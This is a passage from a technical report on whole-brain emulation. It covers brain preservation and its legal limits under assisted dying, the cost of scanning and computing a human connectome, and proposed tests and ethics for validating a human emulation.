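Song and Dever's *Brain Freeze* gives a rule of thumb that chemical reactions slow by half for every 10°C of cooling. By that rule, the oven test's 12 hours at 60°C is equivalent to 8 days at 20°C, or about 10 months at −32°C. Real tissue may last much longer, since Garrood and colleagues cite fixed brain sections that still took up antibodies after more than 20 years at −20°C. But the oven test falls far short of showing that a preserved brain would last thousands of years.

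### Why the law matters so much

With an animal, the experimenter anaesthetises it and connects pumps that take over from the heart without interruption, much as surgeons do in a heart bypass. Doing this to a person would be illegal, even if they were dying and had asked for it. Instead, the patient has to swallow a lethal prescription, and the team can start only after someone has declared death.

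In spring 2026 Nectome said it would invite terminally ill volunteers to Oregon within months, using the state's assisted-dying law, according to Hoodline's *Portland Brain Freezing Startup Plots Leap From Pig To People* (2026). The surgery took four and a half minutes in one pig. If it goes as fast in a person, a 14-minute limit leaves about nine minutes to notice that the heart has stopped, confirm death and deal with anything unexpected.

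Other legal systems make even this impossible. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* (2026) describes a woman who died at home by assisted suicide. Because her death was legally non-natural, the police and a prosecutor had to release the body before anyone could move it. The autopsy took place 20 hours after death, far too late to preserve the brain's wiring in a traceable state.

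Some of the best ways to extend the window also have to start before death. In rabbits, injecting the sugar alcohol mannitol before stopping blood flow for 15 minutes reduced the unfilled part of the brain from 51% to 8%, and concentrated glucose reduced it to 1.5%. Nectome gives its animals heparin, a blood thinner, shortly before they die. This has a precedent in organ donation, where doctors have given heparin to dying people for a purpose other than treatment. McKenzie and colleagues cite a Canadian group of organ donors, 92% of whom received it before doctors withdrew life support.

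A law that let the procedure begin under anaesthesia would remove most of the time pressure, but Song chose to work within existing law. Ethicists already worry about consent when a company sells a service tied to assisted dying. The worry is reasonable, because a customer who believes that a healthier brain will preserve better has a reason to die sooner. Relying on assisted dying also excludes nearly everyone, including people who die suddenly and those whose dementia prevents them from consenting.

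### Strong fixation can hide the molecules

The mesh that holds a brain together can also cover the sites where antibodies attach. Song says the method keeps virtually all of the brain's proteins, but a protein is of little use for scanning if no label can reach it. *Biostasis* (McKenzie, Wowk and colleagues, 2024) describes the trade-off as excellent preservation of shape "at the cost of altering the tissue’s biomolecular state".

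Formaldehyde fixes tissue more gently and usually leaves more proteins open to labelling, but it holds fine structure less firmly. The right balance depends on which molecules modellers will need, and research on inferring function from structure has not settled that. Garrood and colleagues did not test antibody labelling, although protecting it is the main purpose of their freezer method. The nine months of soaking will already have masked some of the sites where antibodies bind.

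A cheap and useful experiment would be to preserve a pig's brain with the full protocol, then try every candidate antibody on a few slices. It would be best to do this before preserving many people, because their brains can be fixed only once.

| Step | Main choice | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Flushing | How hard to pump | Pressure keeps rising, or the returning fluid clears quickly because it is reaching only a small part of the brain |
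| Fixing | Glutaraldehyde, or formaldehyde alone | Indistinct membranes if too weak, antibodies that won't bind if too strong |
| Adding antifreeze | Pumping for hours, or soaking for months | Shrunken tissue, or uneven brightness on a CT scan |
| Storage | Glass, cold liquid, or fixative in a refrigerator | Holes left by ice, or labels that work less well each year |

### Does a fixed brain still contain its memories?

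Nobody tried to recover a memory from the preserved pigs. Outside scientists stress that fixed tissue is dead and that even a perfect map may not show how to recover a mind. Hayworth thinks this level of preservation almost certainly keeps the necessary information, but neuroscientists are divided, according to a survey. Whether an emulation would be the same person is a separate question.

The best evidence against the critics comes from heart surgery. Surgeons sometimes cool a patient to about 18°C and stop the circulation, which silences the brain's electrical activity, yet the patient wakes up with old memories intact. Long-term memories must therefore survive in some physical form when neurons stop firing. But fixation, unlike cooling, loses some of the brain's chemistry. Kording and colleagues warn that current labels may miss small chemical switches on proteins. If part of a memory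 depends on these switches, the surgical evidence doesn't show that it could be recovered from a fixed brain.

Researchers could test directly whether memories survive preservation in a form that scans can capture. They could train 20 mice to fear one of two boxes, choosing the box at random for each mouse, then preserve the brains and ask analysts to work out from the scans which box each mouse feared. Guessing would produce 15 or more correct answers only about 2% of the time. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the analysts might not know where to look.

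### A delay that costs people

Preservation can run late without delaying the first human emulation. In the invented example used for the mouse, scanning a human brain begins in year 12, so a preservation method expected to pass its test in year 5 could be up to seven years late. The first emulation will probably be generic and needs only one suitable brain, which a donor could provide shortly before the scan.

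Any delay in developing good preservation matters for person-specific emulation, because a person who dies before it is available can't be emulated later, however good the scanners become. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that one in a thousand of them would have chosen preservation and could have received it in time. Each year of delay would then deprive 60,000 people of the chance to be emulated, and a five-year delay would deprive 300,000, even if the date of the first emulation didn't change. Just as many would miss out if a method worked but was illegal or unaffordable.

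People who are already well preserved can wait if scanners arrive late, as long as their storage doesn't fail. If the yearly risk of losing a brain to bankruptcy, neglect or a broken freezer is q, the chance that it survives t years is (1 − q)ᵗ. On Schons's dates, a brain stored in 2027 would wait about 20 years for the first human emulation if all goes well and about 70 if it doesn't. The wait for an emulation of a specific person would probably be longer. With a yearly risk of 1%, the brain has an 82% chance of surviving 20 years but a 49% chance of surviving 70. Cutting the risk to 0.1% raises the chance of surviving 70 years to 93%, so a provider's finances and backup freezers may matter as much to its customers as the quality of its chemistry.

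## Scanning and reconstructing a human brain

The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses is about half the size of a grain of rice. Shapson-Coe et al. (2024) mapped this cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, which surgeons had removed from an epilepsy patient to reach a deeper lesion. According to Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain*, the sample contains about 16,000 neurons, 32,000 glia and 150 million synapses. The images fill 1.4 petabytes, and a whole brain has about 1.2 million times the sample's volume.

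ScienceAlert reports 5,019 slices with an average thickness of 34 nanometres. One electron microscope took 326 days to image them. Software then traced the cells, but the original release included only 104 proofread cells, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Expert reviewers needed more than 3.5 hours to correct each neuron. Correcting all 16,000 at that speed would take about 31 person-years.

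The tissue also came from a living patient, so it avoided the damage that a donated whole brain suffers after death.

### Counting microscope-years

Nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain, so every estimate for a human brain extrapolates from much smaller samples. A convenient unit for scanning is the microscope-year, the work one microscope does running day and night for a year.

For a mouse brain, Zanichelli and colleagues project at best four years with 20 electron microscopes, or 80 microscope-years. A human brain is 2,400 times larger:

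80 × 2,400 = 192,000 microscope-years

This figure is optimistic. Collins, Huffman and Koene calculate in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2025) that the machine that imaged the human cortex sample would need 1.05 million years to image a whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues also cite an estimate that a ten-year scan would need 30,000 electron microscopes, or 300,000 microscope-years.

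For expansion microscopy, the best starting point is LICONN, which Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*. At the speed of their experiment, 0.001 cubic millimetres in 6.5 hours, a human brain would take

(1,200,000 / 0.001) × 6.5 hours = 7.8 billion hours, or about 900,000 microscope-years

Better optics could greatly reduce this time. ExA-SPIM, a microscope the Allen Institute built for large expanded samples, records voxels about 56 times as fast. If a microscope could image LICONN's tissue at that speed and in the same detail, the total would fall to about 16,000 microscope-years.

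Nobody has shown that this pairing works, and ExA-SPIM itself is too coarse. Its voxels are at least 1,000 nanometres wide. Collins and colleagues calculate that each voxel would span about 42 nanometres of the original brain, even in tissue expanded 24-fold. They assume that voxels of this elongated shape must span 13 nanometres or less for tracing. Meeting that limit with ExA-SPIM would require expanding the tissue about 77-fold, and recent methods reach about 40-fold. The figure of 16,000 is best read as a specification for a microscope that nobody has built yet.

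Collins and colleagues calculate a similar total, 11,363 microscope-years, for a different method that combines 4.5-fold expansion with VIPS. In VIPS, a microscope images the top layer of a gel, and a sheet of ultraviolet light then dissolves that layer to expose the next. The calculation treats voxel size as the resolution, which they acknowledge is a best case. Light microscopes normally blur details finer than about 250 nanometres, which corresponds to about 56 nanometres of original tissue after 4.5-fold expansion. The thinnest axons are only about 50 nanometres wide, so the images might not be sharp enough to trace, even though the speed may be achievable.

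### Machines, staff and storage

Microscopes can work in parallel, so a project can scan faster by using more of them. The table assumes an electron microscope costs $4 million, the price Collins and colleagues give for the model used on the human sample. It assumes $300,000 for LICONN's microscope and $250,000 for the faster one.

| Method | Microscopes for a one-year scan | Their cost | Microscopes for a five-year scan | Their cost |
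|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | 190,000 | $760 billion | 38,000 | $150 billion |
| LICONN as demonstrated | 900,000 | $270 billion | 180,000 | $54 billion |
| LICONN tissue, optics 56 times faster | 16,000 | $4 billion | 3,200 | $0.8 billion |

Maintaining an electron microscope for three to five years costs about as much as buying it. Cheaper microscopes would help. Collins and colleagues describe a model that costs about $500,000, four of which could image a cubic millimetre in 37 days. Scanning a human brain in five years would take about 97,000 of them, which would cost $49 billion to buy.

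The tissue work looks manageable by comparison. If technicians cut the brain into 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre and spend 1.5 hours handling each, the work would take 1.8 million hours. That would occupy 1,000 people for one year or 200 people for five. With three or four rounds of staining, handling would take about 2.5 hours per block, and a one-year scan would need nearly 1,700 people.

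However, these figures depend on a whole block going through the process in one piece. High-expansion protocols typically use sections 50 to 70 micrometres thick, so each block would become about 15 sections. If every section needed as much handling as a block, a one-year scan would need at least 15,000 people, or many robots.

The raw images would occupy about 2.4 zettabytes (2.4 billion terabytes) at a resolution of 10 nanometres and two bytes per voxel. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 16 zettabytes for all the storage in the world in 2025. The hard disks would cost about $26 billion at $11 per terabyte, the 2023 price that Collins and colleagues use. If the 128-fold compression that works for electron microscope images works as well on images of expanded tissue, it would reduce the data to 19 exabytes and the cost to about $200 million.

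The computers would have to compress the images as they arrive. For a one-year scan, compression would cut the data flow from about 600 terabits a second to 5. Google has built data centres that carry 13,000 terabits a second internally, so the network is unlikely to be the obstacle.

### Why one estimate is $4 billion and another $100 billion

Schons estimates that a first human connectome would cost about $100 billion at current prices for microscopes and storage, based on multiplying the cost of a first mouse connectome by 1,000. Later human connectomes would cost tens of billions, because the project would already own the microscopes.

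The $4 billion in the table's last row covers only microscopes and depends on the 56-fold gain in speed, which would come from an unproven improvement in optics. Without it, LICONN's microscopes alone would cost between $54 billion and $270 billion. That range includes Schons's estimate, so the speed gain accounts for most of the gap between the two estimates.

Even with the faster optics, scanning a brain would cost roughly $4–7 billion, not including the cost of tracing neurons. This assumes a five-year project that stains the tissue four times and images all of it after each round. The project would need 12,800 microscopes, costing $3.2 billion, and about $0.8 billion of storage for compressed images. At $100,000 per person-year, handling the tissue would cost between $0.2 billion for whole blocks and $2.5 billion for thin sections.

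### One cent per neuron

A human connectome for $1 billion would have to cost about one cent per neuron:

$1 billion / 86 billion neurons ≈ 1.2 cents

A cost of 1.2 cents per neuron is roughly a ten-thousandth of the $100 per neuron in recent fish projects. At the $10 hourly wage used earlier for outsourced proofreading, it would buy about four seconds of work. Each neuron in the human cortex sample took about 3,000 times as long to proofread.

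Google's PATHFINDER software would not close this gap by itself. Proofreading a human brain at the rate used earlier for a mouse brain would take 18 billion hours, or about 10 million person-years, and cost $180 billion at the same wage. To keep the total cost of scanning and proofreading to $1 billion, software would have to cut the human effort by another factor of 180, even if the scan were free.

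Protein barcodes will probably not help much either, because neurons have to make the marker proteins while they are alive. A donor would need gene therapy throughout the brain before death, and the therapy would have no medical benefit.

In their report's summary, Zanichelli and colleagues project that connectomes will cost about $1 per neuron by 2030. Mapping a whole human brain would still cost $86 billion at that price. Their list of what $1 billion could buy includes only partial human connectomes.

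### Chemistry sets the pace for each block

Technicians fix the brain first, possibly decades before the scan. They then cut it and soak each piece in chemicals that form a gel throughout the tissue. They loosen the proteins so that the tissue can stretch, and add water to make the gel swell. To expand it further, they form another gel inside the first and repeat the swelling. Antibodies and dyes must also soak in before imaging can start. For thin sections, the process takes four or five days from fixing to imaging.

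Cutting the brain into thicker pieces takes fewer cuts, but each piece takes much longer to process because the time a chemical needs to diffuse through tissue grows with the square of the thickness. A soak that takes one hour in a 70-micrometre section would take about 200 hours in a one-millimetre block. With more money, a lab can process more pieces at once, but it can't finish any one piece much sooner.

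A human brain expanded 24-fold could be more than 3.5 metres long, according to Collins and colleagues, so it has to be cut into sections. There is still no reliable way to do this, either before or after expansion. Expanded gel is hard to cut cleanly, and the supports that normally hold a brain steady during cutting could stop it from expanding afterwards.

Electron microscopy doesn't require the gel but needs far more slices. If each slice measures 3 by 3 millimetres and is 40 nanometres thick, a human brain yields about 3.3 billion slices. Collins and colleagues calculate that 200 automatic cutting machines would take 11.4 years to make them. A five-year scan would need about 460 machines, as well as the microscopes.

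### Scan now, or wait for the right labels?

An electron microscope scan would leave out nearly all the molecules. Expansion microscopy can include them, but each additional set of labels requires another pass through the microscope. If one pass can show five molecules, 20 molecules take four passes and 100 molecules take 20 passes. Even with the fast optics, 20 passes would take 320,000 microscope-years, more than the projected total for electron microscopy. Schons warns that accurate models might need hundreds of molecular labels.

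Software may reduce the number of stains a scan needs. Tavakoli and colleagues trained a program to predict the positions of several synaptic proteins from the shapes in the image, and it predicted them well in tissue left out of the training. A scan could skip the stain for any molecule that software can predict this well. This won't work for differences that don't visibly affect shape, which may include some of the receptor differences that store a person's memories.

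The case for scanning early depends on how much of the spending a second scan can reuse. In an invented example, a scan takes five years and costs $10 billion, including $6 billion for reusable microscopes, and researchers will know the right labels in four years.

| Decision | Finish | Money wasted |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the labels | Year 9 | None |
| Scan now, labels turn out right | Year 5 | None |
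| Scan now, labels turn out wrong | Year 9, with a second brain | $3.2 billion |

If the labels are wrong, the project stops in year 4 and starts again, wasting $3.2 billion of the $4 billion for tissue work, staff and storage. If the odds of choosing the right labels are even, starting now saves two years on average, at an expected loss of $1.6 billion. A rich funder who only wants a generic emulation might reasonably accept that. For a person-specific emulation, waiting is much better, because a well-preserved brain can stay in storage until researchers know what to measure.

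The imaging method also affects how easily technicians can correct a wrong guess. Some electron microscopy methods collect the slices on tape, so technicians can image them again and sometimes add a stain. VIPS dissolves each layer after imaging it, so they can't add a missing label later. If two methods are otherwise about equally good, the one that keeps the tissue is the better choice for a first human scan.

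### X-rays as an alternative

X-rays penetrate much thicker tissue than electrons do, so a project could cut the brain into sections two or three millimetres thick. SYNAPSE, an Asia-Pacific collaboration, plans to image a whole human brain this way at about ten synchrotrons (particle accelerators that produce intense X-rays). It has reached one cubic millimetre a minute. At that rate, a single beam could scan a human brain in 2.3 years.

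SYNAPSE's resolution of 300 nanometres is fine enough to show cells and long-range fibres, but not synapses. *Synchrotron X-ray imaging of soft biological tissues* describes higher-resolution imaging in which researchers traced the connections of neurons in mouse cortex and followed motor axons from a fly's leg to its central nervous system. Another group has imaged individual synapses with X-rays. However, these samples were small, and high doses of X-rays damage tissue. Expanding the brain before scanning might make its synapses visible at SYNAPSE's speed, but that is still a theoretical proposal.

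Collins and colleagues recommend exploring X-ray methods before anyone makes an enormous investment in a human connectome. This is good advice, since the electron microscopes alone could cost $150 billion. X-ray imaging usually leaves the sample intact, so a project could X-ray the brain before cutting it finely and use even a coarse map to put the blocks back in the right positions, provided that the radiation doesn't spoil the labels.

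### Lost slices, misaligned blocks and when to call the scan complete

With 3.3 billion slices, some losses are certain. If technicians lose one slice in a thousand at random, there will be about 3,300 places where two neighbouring slices are missing and about three where three in a row are missing. Software can sometimes follow an axon across one missing slice, but the thinnest axons become harder to match as the gap widens. Real losses probably come in clusters, since one damaged knife can spoil many slices in a row.

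Misaligned images cause errors even when no tissue is missing. The best software leaves about 0.06% of neighbouring image pairs misaligned. An axon that runs straight through a millimetre of tissue crosses 25,000 slices, so it would pass through about 15 misaligned pairs. Many of these will be harmless, but Zanichelli and colleagues call misalignment a dominant cause of tracing errors.

Expanded blocks have fewer cuts, but a mistake at any one cut can do more damage. At the axon density of the mouse cortex sample, around 2 million axons cross each square millimetre. If the software places a block 100 nanometres out of position, twice the width of the thinnest axons, it could join many axons to their neighbours. An axon 100 millimetres long crosses about 100 cuts between blocks. If the software matches the axon correctly 99% of the time at each cut, the chance of tracing its whole length is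 37%, rising to 90% if the accuracy at each cut is 99.9%.

A scan should count as complete only when it covers at least 95% of the brain's volume and the finished map of every major region passes the same retracing tests as a mouse map. The staining needs a separate check, because a synapse could appear to have fewer receptors only because its block was processed in a different year. Adding a piece of the same reference tissue to every batch would show whether the brightness of the labels had changed.

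### If the scan is late

A project can make up for some delays by spending more money. Suppose it planned to run 3,200 of the fast microscopes for five years but starts a year late. It can still finish on the original date with 4,000 microscopes, and the extra 800 would cost $200 million. It would also need 25% more capacity for cutting and staining, so this works best if the project learns of the delay early enough to hire and train people.

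A delay in inventing the fast optics is harder to make up with money, because the existing alternatives cost tens of billions of dollars more. Collins and colleagues think an expansion-based human scan might be feasible in 25 to 50 years (2050 to 2075, counting from 2025), though they call this highly uncertain. Schons's optimistic date for a finished human emulation is the late 2040s, before that range begins. Huffman works at E11 Bio and Koene at the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, so hostility to the goal probably doesn't explain the later dates.

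The worst delay comes from finishing a scan that measured the wrong things, because scanning destroys the brain and the team has to start again with another. With the same 3,200 microscopes, a second scan that starts in year 5 ends in year 10. Buying 9,600 more for $2.4 billion would shorten the second scan to about 15 months, plus time for setup and tissue processing.

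## Running a human emulation and showing that it works

Once a team has scanned a brain and inferred what each neuron does, the team still has to load the model into a computer, give it a body and test it. The largest AI clusters may already have enough computing power. Testing is the bigger problem, because nobody can record or manipulate a living human brain the way researchers do with flies and mice.

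### From synapses to a number of chips

In the simplest case, every neuron is a point neuron. Schons estimates that each one needs one to ten million operations a second, so a human brain needs

86 billion × (1 to 10 million) ≈ 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations a second

The model also needs 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory, at the 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron used earlier for the mouse. Schons assumes more processing, about 10¹⁹ operations a second, and estimates that it would take 20,000 GPUs.

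Zanichelli and colleagues also consider a more detailed case, in which each neuron has five compartments with their own ion channels and each synapse changes briefly with use. If the computer updates everything 10,000 times a second, it needs about 3.45 million operations a second per neuron and 80,000 per synapse:

neurons: 86 billion × 3.45 million ≈ 0.03 × 10¹⁹

synapses: 170 trillion × 80,000 ≈ 1.36 × 10¹⁹

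The total is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, and synapses account for 98% of it.

An H100, a GPU common in AI clusters, can do about 67 trillion of these operations a second, so the arithmetic would take about 210,000 H100s. Reading the data from memory would take far more. If each synapse occupies 16 bytes and the chips read all 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second, they must read 27 billion billion bytes a second. An H100 reads about 3 trillion bytes a second from its memory, so this would take about 9 million H100s.

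Nearly all of that computation is unnecessary, because a typical neuron fires only about once a second and little happens at its synapses in between. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it, and each update takes about 100 operations. The synapses then need only 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, and the total falls to about 3 × 10¹⁷. The actual reduction would be smaller because spikes also have to travel between chips. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that the advantage can shrink in large, dense networks with high firing rates.

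Memory capacity then determines the size of the machine, which has to store every synapse whether it is active or not. At 16 bytes each, the synapses take up 2.7 petabytes. Adding the variables for long-term learning roughly doubles this, and storing some numbers less precisely brings it down to about 3.5 petabytes. That would fill the memory of roughly 40,000 H100s, which hold 80 gigabytes each. If the builders could leave out the weakest synapses without harm, 10,000 might be enough, but nobody has shown that this would work.

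According to Zanichelli and colleagues' 2025 survey, the AI company xAI already had 100,000 H100 chips in its Colossus cluster, with enough memory for two copies of the 3.5-petabyte model. The largest clusters of late 2026 are bigger. A human emulation at this level of detail would therefore not have to wait for a new kind of computer, though someone would have to write software to synchronize tens of thousands of chips.

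Waiting for better hardware would help less than the growth in processing speed suggests. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak processing speed has tripled, while the links between chips have become only 1.4 times faster. At those rates, ten years makes processing 243 times faster but the links about five times faster.

All these figures hold only if five compartments per neuron are enough. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates for a human brain ran from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second, depending on how much biology the model has to include. The top of that range is about 70 billion times the detailed case above, and no foreseeable machine could reach it.

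### The Fudan simulation

The Fudan University model shows that a computer can run 86 billion simple neurons at once. Lu, Du and colleagues (2022) ran the model on 14,012 GPUs with 16 gigabytes of memory each (*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*). One second of brain activity took 65 seconds to compute when the neurons fired about 7 times a second, and 119 seconds when they fired about 30 times. Schons attributes the slowness mainly to communication between the GPUs.

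The model has 47.8 trillion synapses, or about 560 per neuron, whereas a real human neuron can have as many as 10,000. It advances in steps of 1 millisecond, ten times as long as those in the detailed case above.

The team started with MRI scans of one of its own members. It divided the brain into about 24,000 blocks and gave each block neurons in proportion to its grey matter. Another type of scan, which tracks water moving along bundles of axons, supplied the probability that neurons in two blocks connect, but it can't show which way signals travel. The computer then drew individual connections at random from these probabilities, so the model doesn't reproduce any particular synapse in that person's brain.

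At rest, the model's simulated blood-oxygen signals had an average correlation of 0.93 with the person's real ones, but the program had repeatedly adjusted synapse strengths to fit those same recordings. In a second experiment, the person rated how pleasant a series of pictures was. The team gave the model no pictures, only an input calculated to make its visual area match the recorded activity. The correlation was over 0.98 in the visual area, where the team had fitted it, but averaged only 0.53 across the brain.

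Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a good match to these signals is limited evidence of scientific value, and that the model omits learning and synaptic delays. The model is a serious achievement in computing, but it doesn't meet the connectome condition for an emulation, and using more GPUs wouldn't change that.

### Stanford's digital twin

On November 2, 2026, Stanford University announced a project that starts from recorded brain activity. Its researchers plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people (about 140 hours each) over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Private donors are funding the project, and Stanford has not disclosed the amount.

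Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes a plan to record volunteers' brain activity while they watch and listen to natural scenes, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. The team will record each task with a powerful MRI scanner, which locates activity to about a millimetre, and separately with wearable magnetic sensors, which time it to the millisecond. It will then test its brain model on conditions left out of training, on other laboratories' data and against simpler models. Chan's *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (2026) reports that the team hopes to help doctors detect and treat brain disorders.

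The Stanford project calls its model a digital twin, a term with very different meanings. IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* (2026) uses it for a copy of a single brain that can still learn and adapt. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) uses it for a model that predicts how the brain responds to almost any sight or sound, which is closer to Stanford's model.

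Neither is an emulation, because the training data don't determine the wiring. An MRI scanner with millimetre resolution reduces the activity of thousands of neurons to one slowly changing number, and a great many circuits could produce the same sequence. The magnetic sensors are fast, but they combine signals from even larger groups of neurons.

The Stanford team proposes that the model will have a higher resolution than any of the team's instruments if it is fitted to fine spatial data, fast temporal data and behaviour together. The team could test this against electrode measurements from surgical patients. Even if the test succeeded, the model would probably predict activity better without showing what causes it. Still, the recordings would be useful to emulation builders, who will need to know how 100 ordinary brains respond to the same film.

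### Single regions and surgical patients

A human emulation has to pass the same three kinds of test as an animal emulation: activity, intervention and behaviour. Single brain regions are a sensible place to start testing because they have the best comparison data and make failures easiest to trace.

Those data come mostly from people having brain surgery. Zanichelli and colleagues describe studies in which surgeons inserted fine probes for 10 to 20 minutes and recorded up to about 100 neurons at once. In one study, eight patients listened to speech while the probes recorded a total of 685 neurons in an area that processes sound. Individual neurons responded to particular consonants, vowels or changes in pitch. An emulation of this area should contain similar neurons in similar proportions and at similar depths.

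A pass would be good evidence that the inference rules work on human cells. It would be weak evidence about how regions work together, because the builders have to supply the signals that would normally arrive from elsewhere. The patients were also ill enough to need surgery, and 685 neurons are only about one in every 23 million neurons in the cortex.

The intervention test is hardest to run in humans. Researchers can't use optogenetics in people, and magnetic or deep-brain stimulation affects large groups of neurons at once. They can still inject current into single cells in tissue that surgeons have removed. Drugs are another option. The anaesthetic propofol, for example, strengthens the effect of a common inhibitory receptor. If the builders strengthen that effect throughout the emulation by as much as a realistic dose would, the emulation should become unresponsive.

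### Reflexes and perception

Next, the builders would connect the regions and put the emulation in a virtual body. Its pupils should narrow in bright light, and its eyes should follow a moving pattern. It should also fall for visual illusions that the builders did not use for tuning, and take about as long as a person to recognise a face.

Reflexes are weak evidence on their own. A Japanese team's model of the human cerebellum, with 68 billion neurons, reproduced the reflex that steadies the eyes on a moving scene, although its wiring came from statistical rules rather than a scan. Illusions and reaction times are harder to reproduce by accident because they depend on many brain areas. Repeating the tests with shuffled wiring would show how much of an emulation's success depends on the scan.

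The body also has to be good enough not to spoil the test, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe the disagreement over how good that is. Motor skills are tuned to a particular set of limbs, and hormones constantly affect mood, which suggests copying the original body closely. But people who lose limbs or receive artificial ears remain themselves. For a first emulation, an approximate body with realistic hormones seems sensible, as long as the testers expect some clumsiness.

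### Why fluent talk proves little

Speech from an emulation would persuade the public more than any other result, but it would be poor evidence that the emulation works. A language model can already imitate a person from a diary alone. And if the builders train a network to turn brain activity into speech, that network may learn to produce sensible sentences from almost any activity, just as a trained controller made a worm's connectome walk like a fly.

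The testers should therefore require the words to come from simulated muscles of the mouth and throat, and check that no language model is running anywhere in the system. In recordings from five patients, neurons in the prefrontal cortex represented the sounds of upcoming words in a particular order before the patients spoke. An emulation should show the same sequence. Another good test is to disable areas where stroke damage commonly causes speech problems, which should cause the same problems in the emulation. A language model could describe those symptoms, but it has no corresponding areas to disable.

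### Learning over weeks

In the learning test, the emulation would spend four weeks learning new words, faces and a physical skill, sleeping between sessions, and the testers would compare its learning and forgetting with human volunteers'. Its mood and personality should also stay stable. Slightly wrong plasticity rules might gradually change them.

At the Fudan model's slowest speed, 28 days of experience would take nine years to compute. In real time on 20,000 GPUs, rented for $2 an hour each, one 28-day attempt would cost about $27 million. As with the mouse, the builders would probably need several attempts.

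Passing would show that the emulation learns like a human being. It would not show that it is any particular human being.

### Memories that only the donor holds

To show that an emulation reproduces a particular person, its builders need evidence that the scan captured that person's past. Before death, the donor could answer several hundred questions about private events and leave the answers sealed with an independent institution. Some answers should be checkable against photographs, diaries or other people's testimony that the builders have never seen.

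Suppose the emulation later answers 40 of these questions, each with four options. Guessing would give about 10 correct answers, and the chance of getting 20 or more is about 1 in 1,700. But guessing is too easy a standard, because an imitator who knows the donor's age, job and habits can do better than chance. The testers should therefore give the same questions to close relatives and to a language model trained on everything the donor wrote. They should also ask about events that never happened, because an imitator tends to invent an answer, though people sometimes do too.

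The donor's own memory is unreliable, so the donor should take the test twice, a year apart. If only 85% of the donor's answers match across the two tests, 85% agreement is the most to expect from the emulation.

A donor whose brain is preserved in 2027 has to leave the sealed answers for this test by then, even if nobody uses them until the 2090s. Without them, an excellent emulation might still be impossible to verify.

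The two kinds of emulation have to meet different standards at each stage:

| Stage | Generic emulation | Person-specific emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Single regions | Activity within the range of patients | Also matches any recordings from the donor |
| Reflexes and perception | Responses within the normal human range | Also matches the donor's own reaction times and eyesight |
| Language | Speaks and makes errors like a typical speaker | Also has the donor's accent, vocabulary and languages |
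| Learning | Learns and forgets at a normal human rate | Also resembles the donor's earlier learning |
| Private memories | No requirement | Beats relatives and imitators on the sealed questions |

A generic emulation that passes is evidence that its builders can reproduce how human brains work, but only the last row is evidence that they have kept one person's memories. Even a generic emulation might remember parts of a donor's life, though, if its wiring comes from that donor alone and only its synapse properties are averages.

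### Is it conscious, and is it the same person?

No test on this list can show whether the emulation has experiences. Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on how a system is organised, so an accurate emulation would be conscious. The philosopher David Chalmers supports this by imagining surgeons replacing a brain's neurons with equivalent chips, one at a time. It seems implausible that the person's experience would fade while everything they said and did stayed the same. John Searle objected that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and that simulated neurons need not produce a mind. Supporters of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's physical structure, expect an emulation on an ordinary computer not to be conscious. All sides can expect the emulation to claim to be conscious, because the original person would have done so.

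Philosophers also disagree about identity. Some think a person survives through continuing memories and character, so a good person-specific emulation might be the donor. Others think a person is a living organism, which would mean the donor died and the emulation is someone new. Copying is a problem for the first view, because two running emulations would have equal claims to be the donor but can't both be the same individual. Derek Parfit concluded from such cases that psychological continuity matters more than strict identity. If an emulation recalled the donor's private memories, that could show psychological continuity, but it wouldn't show which view of identity is right.

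### Consent to run a possible person

Early emulations raise the most urgent ethical problem, because they will probably be faulty. An emulation might wake without working senses, have constant seizures or feel pain it can't report. Zanichelli and colleagues deliberately left ethics out of their technical report, and current rules for research on people and animals were not written for software.

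Given the uncertainty, a review board should treat a whole human emulation as a possible research subject. It could require the builders to finish testing single regions before running a whole brain, start with runs of a few seconds, and set each run to stop automatically if activity resembles a seizure or severe pain. Running dozens of copies in parallel would speed up the learning tests but multiply any suffering.

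The donor's consent should say whether the builders may copy, pause, alter or delete the emulation, and this should apply to generic emulations too. Once an emulation can understand a request for consent, the board would have to ask it for consent as well. The emulation might refuse four weeks of memory tests, and respecting that refusal could leave the builders unable to finish validating a working emulation.

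### When the last step is late

This is the last milestone, so any delay here postpones the finish by the same amount. In the invented schedule used for the mouse, the human scan ends in year 20 and building and testing the emulation take another four years, so it is finished in year 24. If a faulty plasticity rule adds 18 months of testing, the finish moves to the middle of year 25.

Ethical approval delays the finish only if the builders apply too late. If approval takes three years and they apply during the eight-year scan, it adds no delay. If they wait until the scan is done and can't run anything until approval arrives, the finish moves to year 27.

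Disagreement over the tests can also leave the milestone without an agreed date. One team might announce success in year 22, when its emulation first holds a conversation. Other scientists might wait for the learning tests in year 24, and the donor's family might accept only the sealed answers in year 26. To avoid this, the funders should publish the tests, pass marks and judges' names before the human scan begins, with separate dates for a generic and a person-specific emulation.

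## Calculating how a delay at each milestone moves the final date

The calendar below illustrates how a delay at one milestone affects the final date. It is not a forecast. Most of its durations are guesses, but they are good enough for this purpose. Its dates agree with Schons's optimistic estimates of a small-brain emulation between 2029 and 2034, a mouse emulation in the 2030s and a human emulation by the late 2040s.

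| Milestone | Date | How the date arises |
|---|---|---|
| Fish dataset | 2027 | Proofreading of the wiring map |
| Fish emulation | 2031 | Four years after the fish dataset |
| Fly emulation | 2033 | Separate from the fish work |
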